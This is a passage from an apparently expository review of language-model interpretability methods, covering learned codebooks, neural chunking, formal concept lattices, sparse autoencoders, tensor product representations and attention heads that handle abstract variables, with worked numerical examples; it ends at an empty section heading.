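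The algorithm updates each code using a running average of the vectors assigned to it. It keeps a running count and a running sum of those vectors, giving 99% of the weight to the past and 1% to the new batch, and sets the code to the sum divided by the count. For example, if a code at (5, 0) has a running count of 100 and a new batch assigns it 100 vectors averaging (4, 1), the code moves to (4.99, 0.01). When a code goes unused for too long, the algorithm moves it to a vector that the current codes fit badly.

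The codebook's memory use rose only from 1.9 to 2.5 gigabytes when Yu and colleagues increased the number of activations from 10,000 to 500,000. Hierarchical clustering needed 229 gigabytes for 200,000 activations. K-means is a faster clustering method that also assigns each activation to the nearest of a fixed number of centres. It took slightly less time than the codebook but needed 17.5 gigabytes for 500,000 activations.

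Yu and colleagues tested whether the items affect the model's decisions by removing them. From the activation the model uses to make its decision, they subtracted the part that points along the assigned item's direction. For example, removing the direction (1, 0) from (3, 2) leaves (0, 2). They then measured how much the model's confidence in its answer changed. The codebook produced a larger change than either clustering method in six of nine comparisons. The size of the change varied greatly between models. On news articles, it was 0.73 for RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, and 0.03 for Llama 2.

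*Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*, by Garg, Yu and colleagues (2025), describes a codebook between two layers. The residual stream carries information forward, so a method that analyses one layer at a time may find the same concept again at the next. Garg and colleagues therefore trained their network to predict the activation at a higher layer, such as layer 12 of BERT, from the activation at a lower one, such as layer 8. During training, the network picks at random among the five nearest codes, with closer codes more likely to be chosen, so that more of the codebook stays in use.

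Their decoder also receives the original lower-layer activations, so the codes don't have to contain all the information needed to predict the higher layer. They argue that this lets the codebook represent high-level concepts. But it also means we can't infer much about how much information the codes contain from how well the decoder predicts that layer.

Garg and colleagues tested the items by removing them from a vector for the whole sentence and measuring the accuracy of a probe they had trained to predict the sentence's label. Their method reduced accuracy the most in 5 of 12 settings, and no competitor led in as many, but clustering did slightly better on all three datasets with Llama 2. The largest reduction was on film reviews with RoBERTa, from about 88% to 6%. The probe was choosing between positive and negative, so losing information alone should have left it right about half the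 time. An accuracy of 6% means that the removal reversed most of its answers.

People could also use the codes to predict the model's judgments. Fourteen annotators saw word clouds of the words assigned to a code and guessed whether the model had judged a film review positive or negative. They matched the model's answer 78% of the time, compared with 54% for clusters, but the test used only 19 reviews.

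Both codebook studies reported their strongest removal effects for RoBERTa, which the researchers had first trained further on labelled examples of the same task. Human labels had therefore shaped the activations before the codebooks were fitted. In one film review labelled negative, "entertainment" was assigned to a code that drew 91% of its words from negative reviews, and in a positive review it was assigned to a code that drew 97% from positive reviews. Training a model to sort reviews strongly encourages such a sharp separation. Although fitting the codebooks required no labels, the results are weaker evidence of what a model learns from text alone.

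### Building the codes into the model

In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) put codebooks inside the model and trained it further, so that it had to compute with them. At each codebook, the model replaces the activation with the sum of the k codes whose directions are closest to the activation's. Each code is either present or absent, with no varying strength, and k can be as low as 1.

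Tamkin and colleagues first tested this on a network trained to predict sequences from an artificial system with 100 states, each written as two digits. The layers they examined had only 128 neurons, but the network also had to distinguish 686 combinations of a state and a following digit. Individual codes came to stand for individual states. On average, a code identified its state with 97% precision, compared with 70% for the best neuron. When they replaced one state's codes with another's, the network's predictions changed to fit the new state.

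Activating codes has produced some of the clearest results for extracted items. In a small model trained on children's stories, activating the codes for fire raised the share of stories mentioning fire from 2.5% to 100%. In a larger model trained on Wikipedia, activating the codes for football raised mentions of football from 7.5% to 95%.

However, the constraint made the models perform worse. In the state experiment, the share of valid moves between states fell from 97% in the original network to 64% in the network whose codes were analysed. In the Wikipedia experiment, the codebook model with 410 million parameters predicted the next token about as well as an ordinary model with 160 million. Training only the codebooks and leaving the model unchanged gave significantly worse performance. The vocabulary of codes was therefore partly imposed by training rather than already present in the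 model.

Bricken and colleagues give a further reason to doubt that forcing sparse activity during training yields clean items. Suppose a model has one neuron, which is either on or off, and must predict the next token in four equally likely situations, A to D, each followed by its own token. If the neuron is on only for A, the model can predict A's token perfectly but must split its probability evenly among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training favours the lower loss, and so the neuron with two unrelated meanings. In practice too, the team found that neurons were not cleanly interpretable even when only one was allowed to be active at a time. They concluded that it was better to train the model normally and extract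 the items afterwards.

*NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) nonetheless describes a language model with a built-in vocabulary. The model compresses short runs of tokens into concept vectors and predicts the next concept from a learned codebook. It divides each vector into segments, each with its own small codebook. With four segments and 256 codes for each, the model would store 1,024 codes but could express 256⁴, or about 4.3 billion, combinations. The model can also weight several codes in a prediction instead of selecting only one.

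### Recurring patterns as chunks

People remember a long string of letters more easily when they can break it into familiar words. Psychologists call such units chunks. Wu, Alaniz and colleagues looked for similar units in neural networks in *Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking* (2025). They proposed that regularities in a network's training data produce recurring patterns in its activity. They define a chunk as a region around an average pattern, which can involve only some of the neurons. An activation belongs to the chunk if its average squared difference from the pattern is below a limit.

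One method for small networks sorts each neuron's values into a few levels and writes the network's state as a string of digits. If three neurons are at levels 2, 1 and 2, the state is "212". When "212" is often followed by "121", the method merges the two into a longer chunk, and it repeats this until no pair is frequent enough to merge. A chunk can therefore cover several steps of a sequence, while a cluster or a code describes one activation at a time. In a small network trained on letter sequences, these strings identified the current input letter perfectly.

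That method is too expensive for large models. For Llama 3, Wu and colleagues used an algorithm that learns 2,000 directions for each layer and tries to maximise the cosine similarity between each activation and the closest direction:

L = −(1/M) Σₘ maxₖ cos(dₖ, xₘ)

Here M is the number of activations, xₘ is one of them, and dₖ is one of the learned directions. In effect this is a nearest-code rule that compares angles instead of distances. The algorithm learned the directions from the text of Jane Austen's *Emma*. In early layers, some directions responded to commas or adjectives. Wu and colleagues interpreted the directions by comparing them with parts of speech.

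Their more impressive result came from a third method, which needs labels. They chose a word such as "cheese", averaged Llama's activations wherever it occurred, and kept the neurons whose values stayed close to that average. Imposing the pattern on the model led it to write about cheese, and setting those neurons to zero could make it avoid the word. This shows that a recurring pattern can influence the output, but not that the 2,000 unlabelled directions do, because the researchers selected these neurons by choosing the word in advance.

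### Concepts arranged in a lattice

A plain list leaves out relations between concepts, such as the fact that every eagle is a bird. Xiong and Staab (2025), in *From Tokens to Lattices*, recovered such relations from BERT using formal concept analysis. In this mathematical theory, a concept is a set of objects paired with a set of attributes, where the attributes are exactly those that all the objects share, and the objects are exactly those that have all the attributes.

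Take Germany, France and Switzerland as objects, with German and French as attributes. Four concepts result:

| Countries | Languages they share |
|---|---|
| Germany, France, Switzerland | None |
| Germany, Switzerland | German |
| France, Switzerland | French |
| Switzerland | German and French |

One concept is below another if it covers only some of the other's objects and requires more attributes. The concept that requires both languages is therefore below each concept that requires one. This ordering forms a lattice, which includes combinations whether or not anyone has named them.

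Xiong and Staab filled in such a table from BERT by giving it sentences with a gap, such as one that names a region and leaves out its official language. They recorded the probability of every candidate word, combined the results from three differently worded sentences, and rescaled the logarithms of the probabilities to a range from 0 to 1. Values above a threshold counted as "yes". An algorithm then found all the concepts and ordered them.

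BERT ranked the correct answer first in up to 75% of cases for official languages, and among the first ten in over 97%. For what animals can do, it ranked the correct answer first in only about 8% of cases. Xiong and Staab suggest that the difference reflects how often each kind of fact appears in Wikipedia, part of BERT's training text. The lattice for languages included a concept covering Switzerland, Luxembourg and Belgium, which they describe as regions where people speak both German and French.

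Nobody defined that concept in advance, but people wrote the sentences that produced it and, in the main experiments, supplied the objects and attributes. Xiong and Staab also describe a way for the model to generate the objects and attributes itself. The method uses the model's output probabilities, not its activations, so the lattice is evidence about distinctions in BERT's predictions. It does not show whether any unit inside BERT corresponds to those distinctions.

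### Describing an activation as a sum

A sparse autoencoder describes an activation as a sum of several items, each with its own strength. Bricken and colleagues call the items features, and they correspond to what are here called latents. In their notation, slightly simplified, an encoder first computes the strength of every latent:

f = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b) + bₑ)

Here x is the activation, Wₑ is a table of learned weights, and b and bₑ are learned offsets. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a latent is either inactive or has a positive strength. A decoder then multiplies each latent's direction dᵢ by its strength fᵢ and adds the results:

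x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ

Training reduces the squared error of this reconstruction plus a penalty on the total strength:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + α Σᵢ fᵢ

Without the penalty, the autoencoder could rebuild activations accurately by using many latents at once, even if none of them meant anything. A larger α leaves fewer latents active but makes the reconstruction worse. The directions have length 1 because otherwise the autoencoder could reduce the penalty by lengthening them and lowering the strengths.

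Suppose the activation is (3, 2) and three latents have directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, −0.8). Strengths of 3, 2 and 0 rebuild the activation exactly, but so do strengths of 3.6, 2.8 and 1. The first set adds up to 5 and the second to 7.4, so the penalty is lower for the first, which uses only two latents.

If the encoder compares the activation with each direction and subtracts 0.5, the results are 2.5, 1.5 and −3.9, and ReLU turns the last into 0. The reconstruction is (2.5, 1.5), with a squared error of 0.5. If α is 1, the loss is 0.5 + 4 = 4.5. The exact reconstruction would have no error but a penalty of 5, so the autoencoder has a lower loss when it underestimates each strength. Researchers call this underestimation shrinkage.

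*A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains several newer designs that try to avoid shrinkage. A TopK autoencoder drops the penalty, keeps the K largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. In the example, with K = 2 and no offset, it keeps strengths of 3 and 2 and rebuilds the activation exactly. With K = 1 it keeps only the 3, and the squared error is 4. The researcher has to choose K, and every activation gets the same number of latents however much information it carries. A gated autoencoder calculates separately whether a latent is active and how strongly, and applies the penalty only to the first calculation.

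Bricken and colleagues chose a simple encoder, one multiplication followed by ReLU, over a much more powerful one because a stronger search might find items that are mathematically present in an activation but that the model cannot read. Their encoder resembles one layer of the model's own MLP, so the model should also be able to detect whatever the encoder can.

### From a one-layer model to large dictionaries

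The 2023 experiment used a transformer with a single layer and 512 MLP neurons. Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 latents on eight billion of its activations. They mostly examined one run with 4,096 latents, eight times the number of neurons. Some latents stopped responding to anything during training, so the algorithm periodically reset them to match activations that the other latents reconstructed poorly.

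They chose such a small model partly because each latent has a nearly linear effect on the model's output, which makes the effect easy to calculate. They acknowledge that this near-linearity also makes the model an unusually favourable case for the theory that concepts are directions.

The following year, Anthropic and OpenAI applied the method to large commercial models. Shu and colleagues describe a latent in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to sycophantic praise, such as "a generous and gracious man". A latent in OpenAI's GPT-4 responds to statements that people have flaws, such as that someone's father wasn't perfect. Both latents are more abstract than anything in the one-layer experiment, and neither depends on a particular word.

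Researchers then published dictionaries for models with public weights. Google DeepMind did so for Gemma 2, and others did for Llama 3.1. Yu and colleagues used two later collections, Gemma Scope 2 (2025), which includes Gemma 3, and Qwen-Scope (2026), which includes Qwen3.5. These collections let researchers look up which latents are active on a text without training an autoencoder themselves. Garg and colleagues report that other recent work extends sparse dictionaries across layers with crosscoders, which track items that several layers share.

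### One item or many, and whether it has a strength

The methods differ in what a single entry can express:

| Method | What an item is | Items per activation | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical clustering | A group of nearby activations | One | None |
| Learned codebook | The nearest of a fixed set of vectors | One | None |
| Codebook features | A vector that the model must use | One or more | None |
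| Unlabelled chunks in large models | The closest recurring direction | One | None |
| Sparse autoencoder | A direction | Several | A positive number |

A method that assigns each activation a single item is seriously limited for finding symbols that recombine, because it needs a separate entry for every combination it can distinguish. To represent 10 colours in 10 shapes, a codebook needs 100 codes, whereas a method that adds directions together needs 20 directions. If training never included a green triangle, the codebook has no code for it and assigns it a nearby one, perhaps the code for a green square. The other method can represent it by adding the directions for green and for triangles. A single code also doesn't show that red circles and red squares share a colour.

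The sum has an advantage only if the model adds its concepts together. The second set of coloured shapes from the previous section is not additive, but four codes would describe it exactly. An autoencoder could also do so, but only by adding a latent for a combination such as blue squares, which makes it more like a codebook.

Strengths add information that on-or-off items lack. A latent can be weakly active on mild praise and strongly active on flattery, while a codebook would need separate codes for the two and would not record which is stronger. But strengths are harder to interpret. Tamkin and colleagues mention the concern that low activity, which people rarely examine, may carry important information from layer to layer. A code is either present or absent, so it cannot carry information this way. Garg and colleagues add that a sparse autoencoder may split one concept among several latents,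 so researchers need an arbitrary threshold to decide which latents count.

It is hard to compare codebooks and autoencoders fairly. Yu and colleagues assigned each token to its single most active latent, averaged the activations assigned to that latent, and removed the resulting direction. This changed a Qwen model's confidence on film reviews by 0.06, compared with 0.30 for their codebook. But keeping only one latent discards an autoencoder's main advantage, and the averaged direction is not the latent's own. They therefore present the test as a comparison between two kinds of explanation, not as a test of which is better. Garg and colleagues removed ten latents at a time and still found almost no effect on Llama and Qwen. They attribute this to concepts being split among latents, so the result doesn't show that the models lack the concepts.

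### What would show that an item is real

Defenders of the list view first check whether the texts that activate an item have something clear in common. Bricken and colleagues measured this for a few latents. One responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active. That share was 98% when the latent was strongly active and 25% when it was barely active, so the description "Arabic script" fits the strong activations much better than the weak ones.

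An item should also be active whenever its concept is present, which is harder to achieve. The Arabic latent missed a common prefix, the equivalent of "the", which activated a different latent instead. Its correlation with a separate measure of whether the text was in Arabic script was 0.74. No individual neuron detected Arabic script nearly as well, and the neuron that tracked the latent best responded to a mixture of non-English languages. The team says it picked these examples because they were easy to analyse. Arabic script can be defined by its characters, unlike, say, text about fantasy games.

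Coherent examples could still reflect patterns in the text that the model never uses. Finding the same item in another model is stronger evidence. Bricken and colleagues trained a second model on the same data from a different random starting point, extracted its latents, and found one whose activity correlated at 0.91 with the Arabic latent's. The item is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one model, although autoencoders trained from different starting points do not always find the same items.

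Recurrence across languages would be better evidence that an item stands for a meaning. A latent active on "dog", "chien" and "Hund" could not be responding to spelling. The Arabic latent is active on Arabic, Farsi and Urdu, but these languages share a script, so it could be responding to the script rather than to meaning.

The most persuasive evidence comes from changing an item and testing whether the output changes as predicted. Autoencoders learn only from activations, so a sensible effect on the model's output is an independent check. When Bricken and colleagues set the Arabic latent to zero, the model became worse at predicting Arabic characters and slightly better at predicting a full stop, which other scripts also use. They also fixed the latent at its highest observed value while the model continued a sequence of numbers, and the continuation changed as they expected.

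Removing an item tests whether the model relied on it for a particular text. Amplifying an item shows that the model can respond to it, but perhaps only at strengths that never occur in that context, such as when the Arabic latent is made strongly active in a list of numbers. The Arabic latent passed both tests, which together are more convincing than either alone.

Even if every item passed these tests, the list might still omit much of what the model does. Avoiding such omissions is the third of the Anthropic team's conditions, and the hardest to meet. For their one-layer model, they claim only that the latents explain "a non-trivial portion" of the MLP layer.

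## The view that symbols are fillers bound to roles

A plain sum of word vectors is the same for "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" because it leaves out how the words are arranged. Arrangement also matters outside language, since 4 − 7 differs from 7 − 4, and "if P, then Q" differs from "if Q, then P". A model that handles such cases correctly must record which element is in which position. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem and usually discuss it in connection with the brain.

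One solution is to list cats-as-subject and cats-as-object as separate items, so that the two sentences could have different sums. But like a codebook, such a list needs an entry for every combination. With 10,000 words in 50 positions, it would need 500,000 items, and *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* argues that the number needed for a whole natural language is unmanageable. The two items for "cats" would also be unrelated to each other.

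On the role-filler view, a model's symbols are fillers, such as "cats", and the model binds them to roles, such as subject, with an operation that works for any filler and role. The same words and positions then need only 10,050 vectors, one for each word and one for each position. This would also let networks recombine the same parts in new arrangements, as Fodor and Pylyshyn demanded.

### How a tensor product stores an arrangement

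Paul Smolensky, the connectionist who denied that words contribute a constant meaning, proposed such an operation in 1990. The tensor product of a filler vector and a role vector multiplies every number in the first by every number in the second. The results form a matrix, with a row for each number in the filler and a column for each number in the role. A tensor product representation (TPR) adds up these matrices for all the pairs in a structure:

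T = Σᵢ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ

Here fᵢ is a filler, rᵢ is its role, and ⊗ is the tensor product. Suppose that the letter Q is (1, 2), the letter M is (3, 1), the role "first" is (1, 0) and the role "second" is (0, 1). The lists QM and MQ then get different matrices:

| Structure | Top row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|
| Q in first place | 1, 0 | 2, 0 |
| M in second place | 0, 3 | 0, 1 |
| **QM (sum of the two above)** | 1, 3 | 2, 1 |
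| M in first place | 3, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Q in second place | 0, 1 | 0, 2 |
| **MQ (sum of the two above)** | 3, 1 | 1, 2 |

A plain sum of the letters would give (4, 3) for both lists.

Multiplying the matrix by the vector for "first" gives the letter in first place. For QM, the top row gives 1 × 1 + 3 × 0 = 1 and the bottom row gives 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 2, so the result is (1, 2), which is Q. The same calculation on MQ gives (3, 1), which is M. This step is called unbinding, and *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (2025) notes that it recovers fillers perfectly when the role vectors are at right angles.

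Other role vectors can work too. If "second" were (1, 1), the matrix for QM would have the rows (4, 3) and (3, 1), and multiplying it by "first" would give (4, 3), a mixture of both letters. But multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (1, 2), which is Q. This works because the dot product of (1, −1) with "first" is 1 and with "second" is 0. Every role has such an unbinding vector as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. McCoy and colleagues note that unbinding can still be quite accurate even when that condition fails.

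A trained network is unlikely to store its matrices this neatly. It might stretch or rotate them, which changes every number but loses no information, much as measuring height in feet instead of metres does. McCoy and colleagues therefore look for a transformed version:

E = W(Σᵢ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

Here W is a table of weights that turns the matrix into a vector of the required length, and b is a constant vector. The letters are no longer visible in E, but a linear procedure can still recover them. In van Gelder's terms, the representation is functionally compositional even though it does not contain its parts.

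### Fitting the equation to a trained network

Smolensky designed these representations by hand. McCoy and colleagues use a method called DISCOVER to test whether ordinary networks learn them on their own. They record a trained network's vectors for many inputs and specify which fillers and roles they think each input contains. An algorithm then searches for the filler vectors, role vectors, W and b that rebuild the recorded vectors with the smallest squared error. Finally, they feed the rebuilt vectors to the rest of the network and count how often its whole output is correct.

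Andreas's tree reconstruction error also fits vectors to a breakdown that people supply, but it measures only how far the fitted vectors are from the network's own. DISCOVER tests whether the network still works when the fitted vectors replace its own, which is more informative because the size of an error may not reflect how much it affects the network's performance.

The first network they examined compresses a list of letters into a single vector and writes out the list in reverse. The letters were the fillers, and five schemes supplied the roles. For the list Q M Z C, they are:

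| Role scheme | Q | M | Z | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
| Right-to-left | Fourth from the end | Third from the end | Second from the end | Last |
| Bidirectional (letters before, letters after) | 0, 3 | 1, 2 | 2, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Neighbouring letters | Start and M | Q and Z | M and C | Z and end |
| Bag-of-words | Present | Present | Present | Present |

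Bidirectional roles gave at least 99.98% accuracy in all ten copies of the network. Right-to-left roles did nearly as well, but left-to-right roles did poorly, which makes sense because the network has to begin its answer with the last letter. The bag-of-words control gives every letter the same role and so reduces to a plain sum. It also did poorly, which confirms that the network stores order.

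The failures show that the equation cannot fit every set of vectors. With left-to-right roles, for example, replacing Q with V in first place must change the vector by the same amount whatever letters follow, and nothing in a network's design guarantees that it will.

McCoy and colleagues repeated the test on four kinds of network and three tasks: copying a list, reversing it, and taking letters alternately from its start and end. They modified one of the networks, a transformer, so that it had to encode the whole list in one vector. Bidirectional roles averaged 97.3% in the worst of the twelve combinations of network and task, and over 99% in the others. Roles based on neighbouring letters always did worse, even though there were 729 of them and only 21 bidirectional roles, so the advantage of bidirectional roles did not come from having more parameters. When the task was to sort letters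 alphabetically, which makes their original order irrelevant, the bag-of-words scheme became a reasonably good fit.

### What a full stop stores

A language model does not produce a single vector for a whole sentence, but earlier research suggested that the activation for a full stop summarises the sentence before it. McCoy and colleagues tested this in seven models: Gemma 3, GPT-2 XL, GPT-OSS-20b, Llama 3.1, OLMo 2, Pythia and Qwen3. For each model, they trained a decoder network to reproduce the preceding words from the full stop's activation alone. The decoder was always right for simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet". It was usually right more than 85% of the time for lists of three to five nouns and more than 50% of the time for sentences with varied grammar, counting any wrong word as a failure.

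The researchers then gave the decoder rebuilt activations in place of the real ones. Using subject, verb and object as roles gave perfect accuracy on the simple sentences. For the lists, bidirectional roles did about as well as the real activations. Bidirectional roles also worked well for the complex sentences, and much better than roles taken from a grammatical analysis. This held even when the researchers trained the decoder to produce a diagram of the sentence's grammar, so the activation at the full stop seems to encode mainly word order.

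On the complex sentences, the decoder often did better with rebuilt activations than with real ones, even though it had been trained only on real ones. For the middle layer of GPT-OSS, its accuracy was 0.96 with the rebuilt activations and 0.71 with the real ones. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the real activations follow the equation approximately, with irregular deviations, and that the decoder learns to rely on the regular part. The rebuilt activations contain only that part, so they are easier to read.

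The explanation is plausible, but some of what is noise to the decoder may be useful to the language model, because the decoder only has to repeat the sentence, while the model uses the same activation to predict what comes next. The experiment also shows only that a newly trained network can read the structure. GPT-OSS itself may not use it.

### Replacing a language model's view of its input

The next experiments used GPT-OSS itself to produce the answers. OpenAI released the model with public weights, which lets researchers replace its activations. McCoy and colleagues gave it six tasks:

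- Arithmetic, such as 7 + −6 × 3.
- Syllogisms, in which the model chooses a conclusion that follows from two premises.
- Predicting the output of a short computer program that changes a list of letters.
- Turning an active sentence into a passive one.
- Changing a sentence from the past tense to the present.
- Turning a statement into a yes/no question.

They left the activations for the instructions and worked examples unchanged. For the problem itself, they replaced every activation at every layer with one calculated from the equation, then let GPT-OSS write its answer.

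Under the best role scheme, each activation stores its own token and all the earlier ones. Each role combines the position of the stored token with the position of the token whose activation stores it. In "The tall poet helped the spy", "tall" therefore has one role in the activation for "poet", the noun it describes, and another in the activation for "spy". With this scheme, accuracy was within 2.36 percentage points of GPT-OSS's own on all six tasks, with the largest gap in arithmetic. Schemes in which each activation stored only its own token did worse, so an activation seems to hold several filler-role pairs at once.

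### Editing one part at a time

If activations are sums of filler-role pairs, changing one pair should change the model's answer in a predictable way. In the earlier example, subtracting "M in second place" from the matrix for QM and adding "Q in second place" gives the rows (1, 1) and (2, 2), which is the matrix for QQ. McCoy and colleagues made such edits to the model's real activations, using the filler and role vectors that DISCOVER learned.

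Across 31 types of edit to GPT-OSS, the model gave the intended new answer 90.3% of the time on average. Some edits changed a filler. Given −2 + 3 × −4, replacing the 3 with an 8 should change the answer from −14 to −34, and edits of this type worked 97.8% of the time. Other edits moved a filler to a new role. For example, editing the activations for "The economists stopped the polite tourists" should make GPT-OSS respond as if the economists were polite. When the task was to change the tense, moving an adjective worked 98.0% of the time, and moving a longer phrase such as "near the lawyer" worked 89.2% of the time.

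When the researchers changed a filler, editing only the activations for its own token usually worked almost as well as also editing those for later tokens. Moving a filler to another role worked much less well unless they edited the later activations too. A word's identity therefore seems to be stored mostly at the word itself, while its place in the sentence is spread over several activations.

These edits might have changed only a word's numerical position. To find out, McCoy and colleagues compared two sentences:

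- The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian.
- The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian.

In both sentences, moving "popular" to the other noun takes it from fifth position to eighth. But in the first sentence it moves from a phrase describing the subject to the object of the verb, and in the second it moves from the object to a phrase describing the object. If only numerical position mattered, an edit calculated for one sentence would work on the other. Across eight versions of the test, edits worked at least 94% of the time on the kind of sentence they were meant for, and between 0% and 61% on the other kind, usually less than 10%. The edits therefore depend on grammar, although less clearly in sentences with clauses such as "who the professor stops".

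### Does the binding extend to new pairs?

Successful edits do not establish that fillers and roles have separate vectors, because the same edit would work in a network with one vector for "3 as the second number" and an unrelated vector for "8 as the second number". McCoy and colleagues therefore withheld some pairs when fitting the equation. For example, they might fit it only to sentences where "scientist" is not the subject, then use it to predict the activations for sentences where "scientist" is the subject. If the network stored each pair separately, the equation could not predict the missing pair from the others.

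The network itself had seen all the pairs, so this tests how it represents them, not whether it can handle new pairs. Networks often handle new pairs badly.

They compared the results with a demanding baseline, which places every letter correctly except those in positions where they never appeared when the equation was fitted. It assigns those letters to the remaining positions at random. With three such letters, there are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 possible assignments, so the baseline accuracy is 1/6. With n such letters, it is 1/n!.

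Accuracy was well above this baseline for almost all the networks trained on letters, and in most layers of the seven language models. In GPT-OSS it was well above the baseline for every task except arithmetic. In the trials used to tune the method, accuracy on arithmetic problems with two unseen pairs was 0.43, below the baseline of 0.5, while accuracy on the other five tasks was at least 0.94. GPT-OSS may store numbers differently depending on their position, or there may be too few digits for the method to learn a general pattern. Either way, the accurate edits in arithmetic are not evidence of systematic binding.

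The method can also fail to find separate vectors for fillers and roles. If these vectors have enough dimensions, W can work as a lookup table with an unrelated entry for every pair. This is a version of the problem Andreas identified for unrestricted operations. McCoy and colleagues therefore added a penalty that favors vectors that use few dimensions. On full-stop activations with five unseen pairs, the penalty raised accuracy from zero to between 0.86 and 0.90 in the three models they used for tuning.

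Because the result depends so heavily on the fitting procedure, the procedure itself might have produced it. To check, they built one artificial encoder that used a tensor product and another that gave each pair its own random vector. DISCOVER fitted both well when it had seen all the pairs. On unseen pairs, it succeeded with the tensor-product encoder but failed completely with the random-vector one. The penalty can therefore help find systematic binding, but it doesn't seem to create it.

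### Who supplied the roles

The main objection to these results is that people chose the fillers and roles. For GPT-OSS, McCoy and colleagues used their knowledge of each task to write a procedure that assigned a role to every token. In arithmetic, a role could be "the second number, negative, in an expression that so far contains only a plus sign". The programming task needed 3,771 such roles. This procedure has therefore worked out the structure of the input before the equation calculates anything. The results show that GPT-OSS can use this structure in the form of a tensor product, but not how the model works it out, which McCoy and colleagues say they are not trying to explain.

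A good fit also does not show which roles the model uses. Bidirectional roles contain all the information in left-to-right roles, so they can fit a network that uses only left-to-right roles. Several other schemes for binding vectors are special cases of the transformed tensor product, and DISCOVER cannot distinguish them. McCoy and colleagues accept these limits because they want to establish that networks bind fillers to roles at all, not to identify the exact scheme.

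They chose the roles themselves for a similar reason, so that they could study how a network stores structure without also having to discover what the structure is. This is sensible, and the chosen roles could have failed, as several did. But it limits what we can conclude from the results about reading a model without human labels, because ordinary conversation has no agreed list of roles. All six tasks are also simple enough for a short program to solve perfectly, and the tests on unseen pairs mostly used sentences or problems with a single fixed pattern.

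Soulos, McCoy and colleagues (2019), in *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks*, introduced ROLE, a method that learns the role scheme instead of taking it from a person. They applied it to a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one element at a time. The network had been trained on SCAN, a task of translating commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. The structure that ROLE found closely reproduced the network's vectors, and editing the vectors according to that structure changed the output as predicted. Roles can therefore be learned, at least for a small network and an artificial language, but someone still has to work out what each learned role means.

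More recent methods also leave part of the work to people. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) trained a probe that recovers the state of a game board from a model's activations. The probe learns a vector for each square (a role) and each colour (a filler), but people supplied the squares and colours as categories. McCoy and colleagues also mention an unsupervised method by Huang and Hahn that divides activation space into parts that behave like variables. Nobody has yet shown whether these parts correspond to roles.

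### Attention heads that handle variables

DISCOVER describes how a network stores structure but not how the network processes it. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) studied this processing in Llama 3 70B by looking at attention heads, the parallel units that make up each attention layer. A head computes a query for the current token and compares it with a key for each available token. It then passes on the values of the tokens whose keys match best.

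The task was to complete patterns of the form ABA, such as "cat dog cat", or ABB, such as "cat dog dog". Each problem contained two full examples and a third with its last word missing. All the words were chosen randomly, so the model couldn't rely on associations between particular words. Llama was right 95% of the time.

Yang and colleagues propose that the model solves the problems in three stages. In early layers, *symbol abstraction heads* detect which words match and represent each word as variable A or B. In middle layers, *symbolic induction heads* use the sequence of variables to predict whether A or B comes next. In later layers, *retrieval heads* find the word currently assigned to the predicted variable. This last stage does the same job as unbinding, which recovers a filler from its role.

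To find the first two kinds of head, the researchers compared pairs of problems in which the same word stands for different variables. "Cat dog cat" and "dog cat cat" both end in "cat", but the last "cat" is A in the first and B in the second. They copied the output of a head from one problem into the other, and measured how far the model's preference moved towards the answer that the swapped variable would give:

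s = (new score for the swapped answer − new score for the original answer) − (the same difference before copying)

For example, if the swapped answer starts 6 points behind the original and ends 4 points ahead, s is 4 − (−6) = 10. A relatively small number of heads had a large effect. They appeared in the expected order across the layers and mostly attended to the words that the three-stage account predicts. To find the retrieval heads, the researchers swapped the words and kept the pattern the same.

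Disabling the highest-scoring heads of any one kind quickly reduced the probability of the correct answer to zero. Disabling low-scoring heads in the same layers had a similar effect only when almost all the heads were disabled. The symbolic induction heads also differ from ordinary induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. The scores for the two kinds correlated at only 0.13.

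This is good evidence about how Llama solves these problems, but the problems are narrow. The results come from one model and two patterns, and the copying and disabling experiments each used only 20 problems. The variables are also not fully abstract, because the outputs of the first two kinds of head still contain some information about the words themselves.

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch on the same two patterns. Their transformers developed symbol abstraction heads but not the other two kinds. Instead, the transformers applied the pattern by gradually rotating the activation until the right word was in the part that determines the output. So even on this simple task, networks can share the first stage and differ in the rest.

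Li and Webb then varied the training data. To test whether a network used an abstract variable, they subtracted its average activation for ABA at the third word, added its average for ABB, and checked whether the answer switched. When any word could be A or B in training, the answer switched 98% of the time. When every word appeared in only one of the two positions, the answer almost never switched, yet the networks still answered similar problems almost perfectly. High accuracy on a symbolic task therefore does not by itself show that a network uses symbols. Switching depended on the variety of the data. With a vocabulary of only 100 words, training on ten patterns instead of two raised the switching rate from 5% to 95%.

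The design of the network mattered much less. A plain multi-layer perceptron, which has no attention, reached 100%. Li and Webb conclude that variety in the data is the main cause of symbolic mechanisms and that attention is not necessary. But the result also raises doubts about the measure. Adding the difference between two averages moves the activation along a single direction, and a defender of the list view could call that direction an item meaning "the third word repeats the second". The test shows that the network represents the pattern independently of the words, but it could do this without binding fillers to roles.

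### Three readings of the evidence

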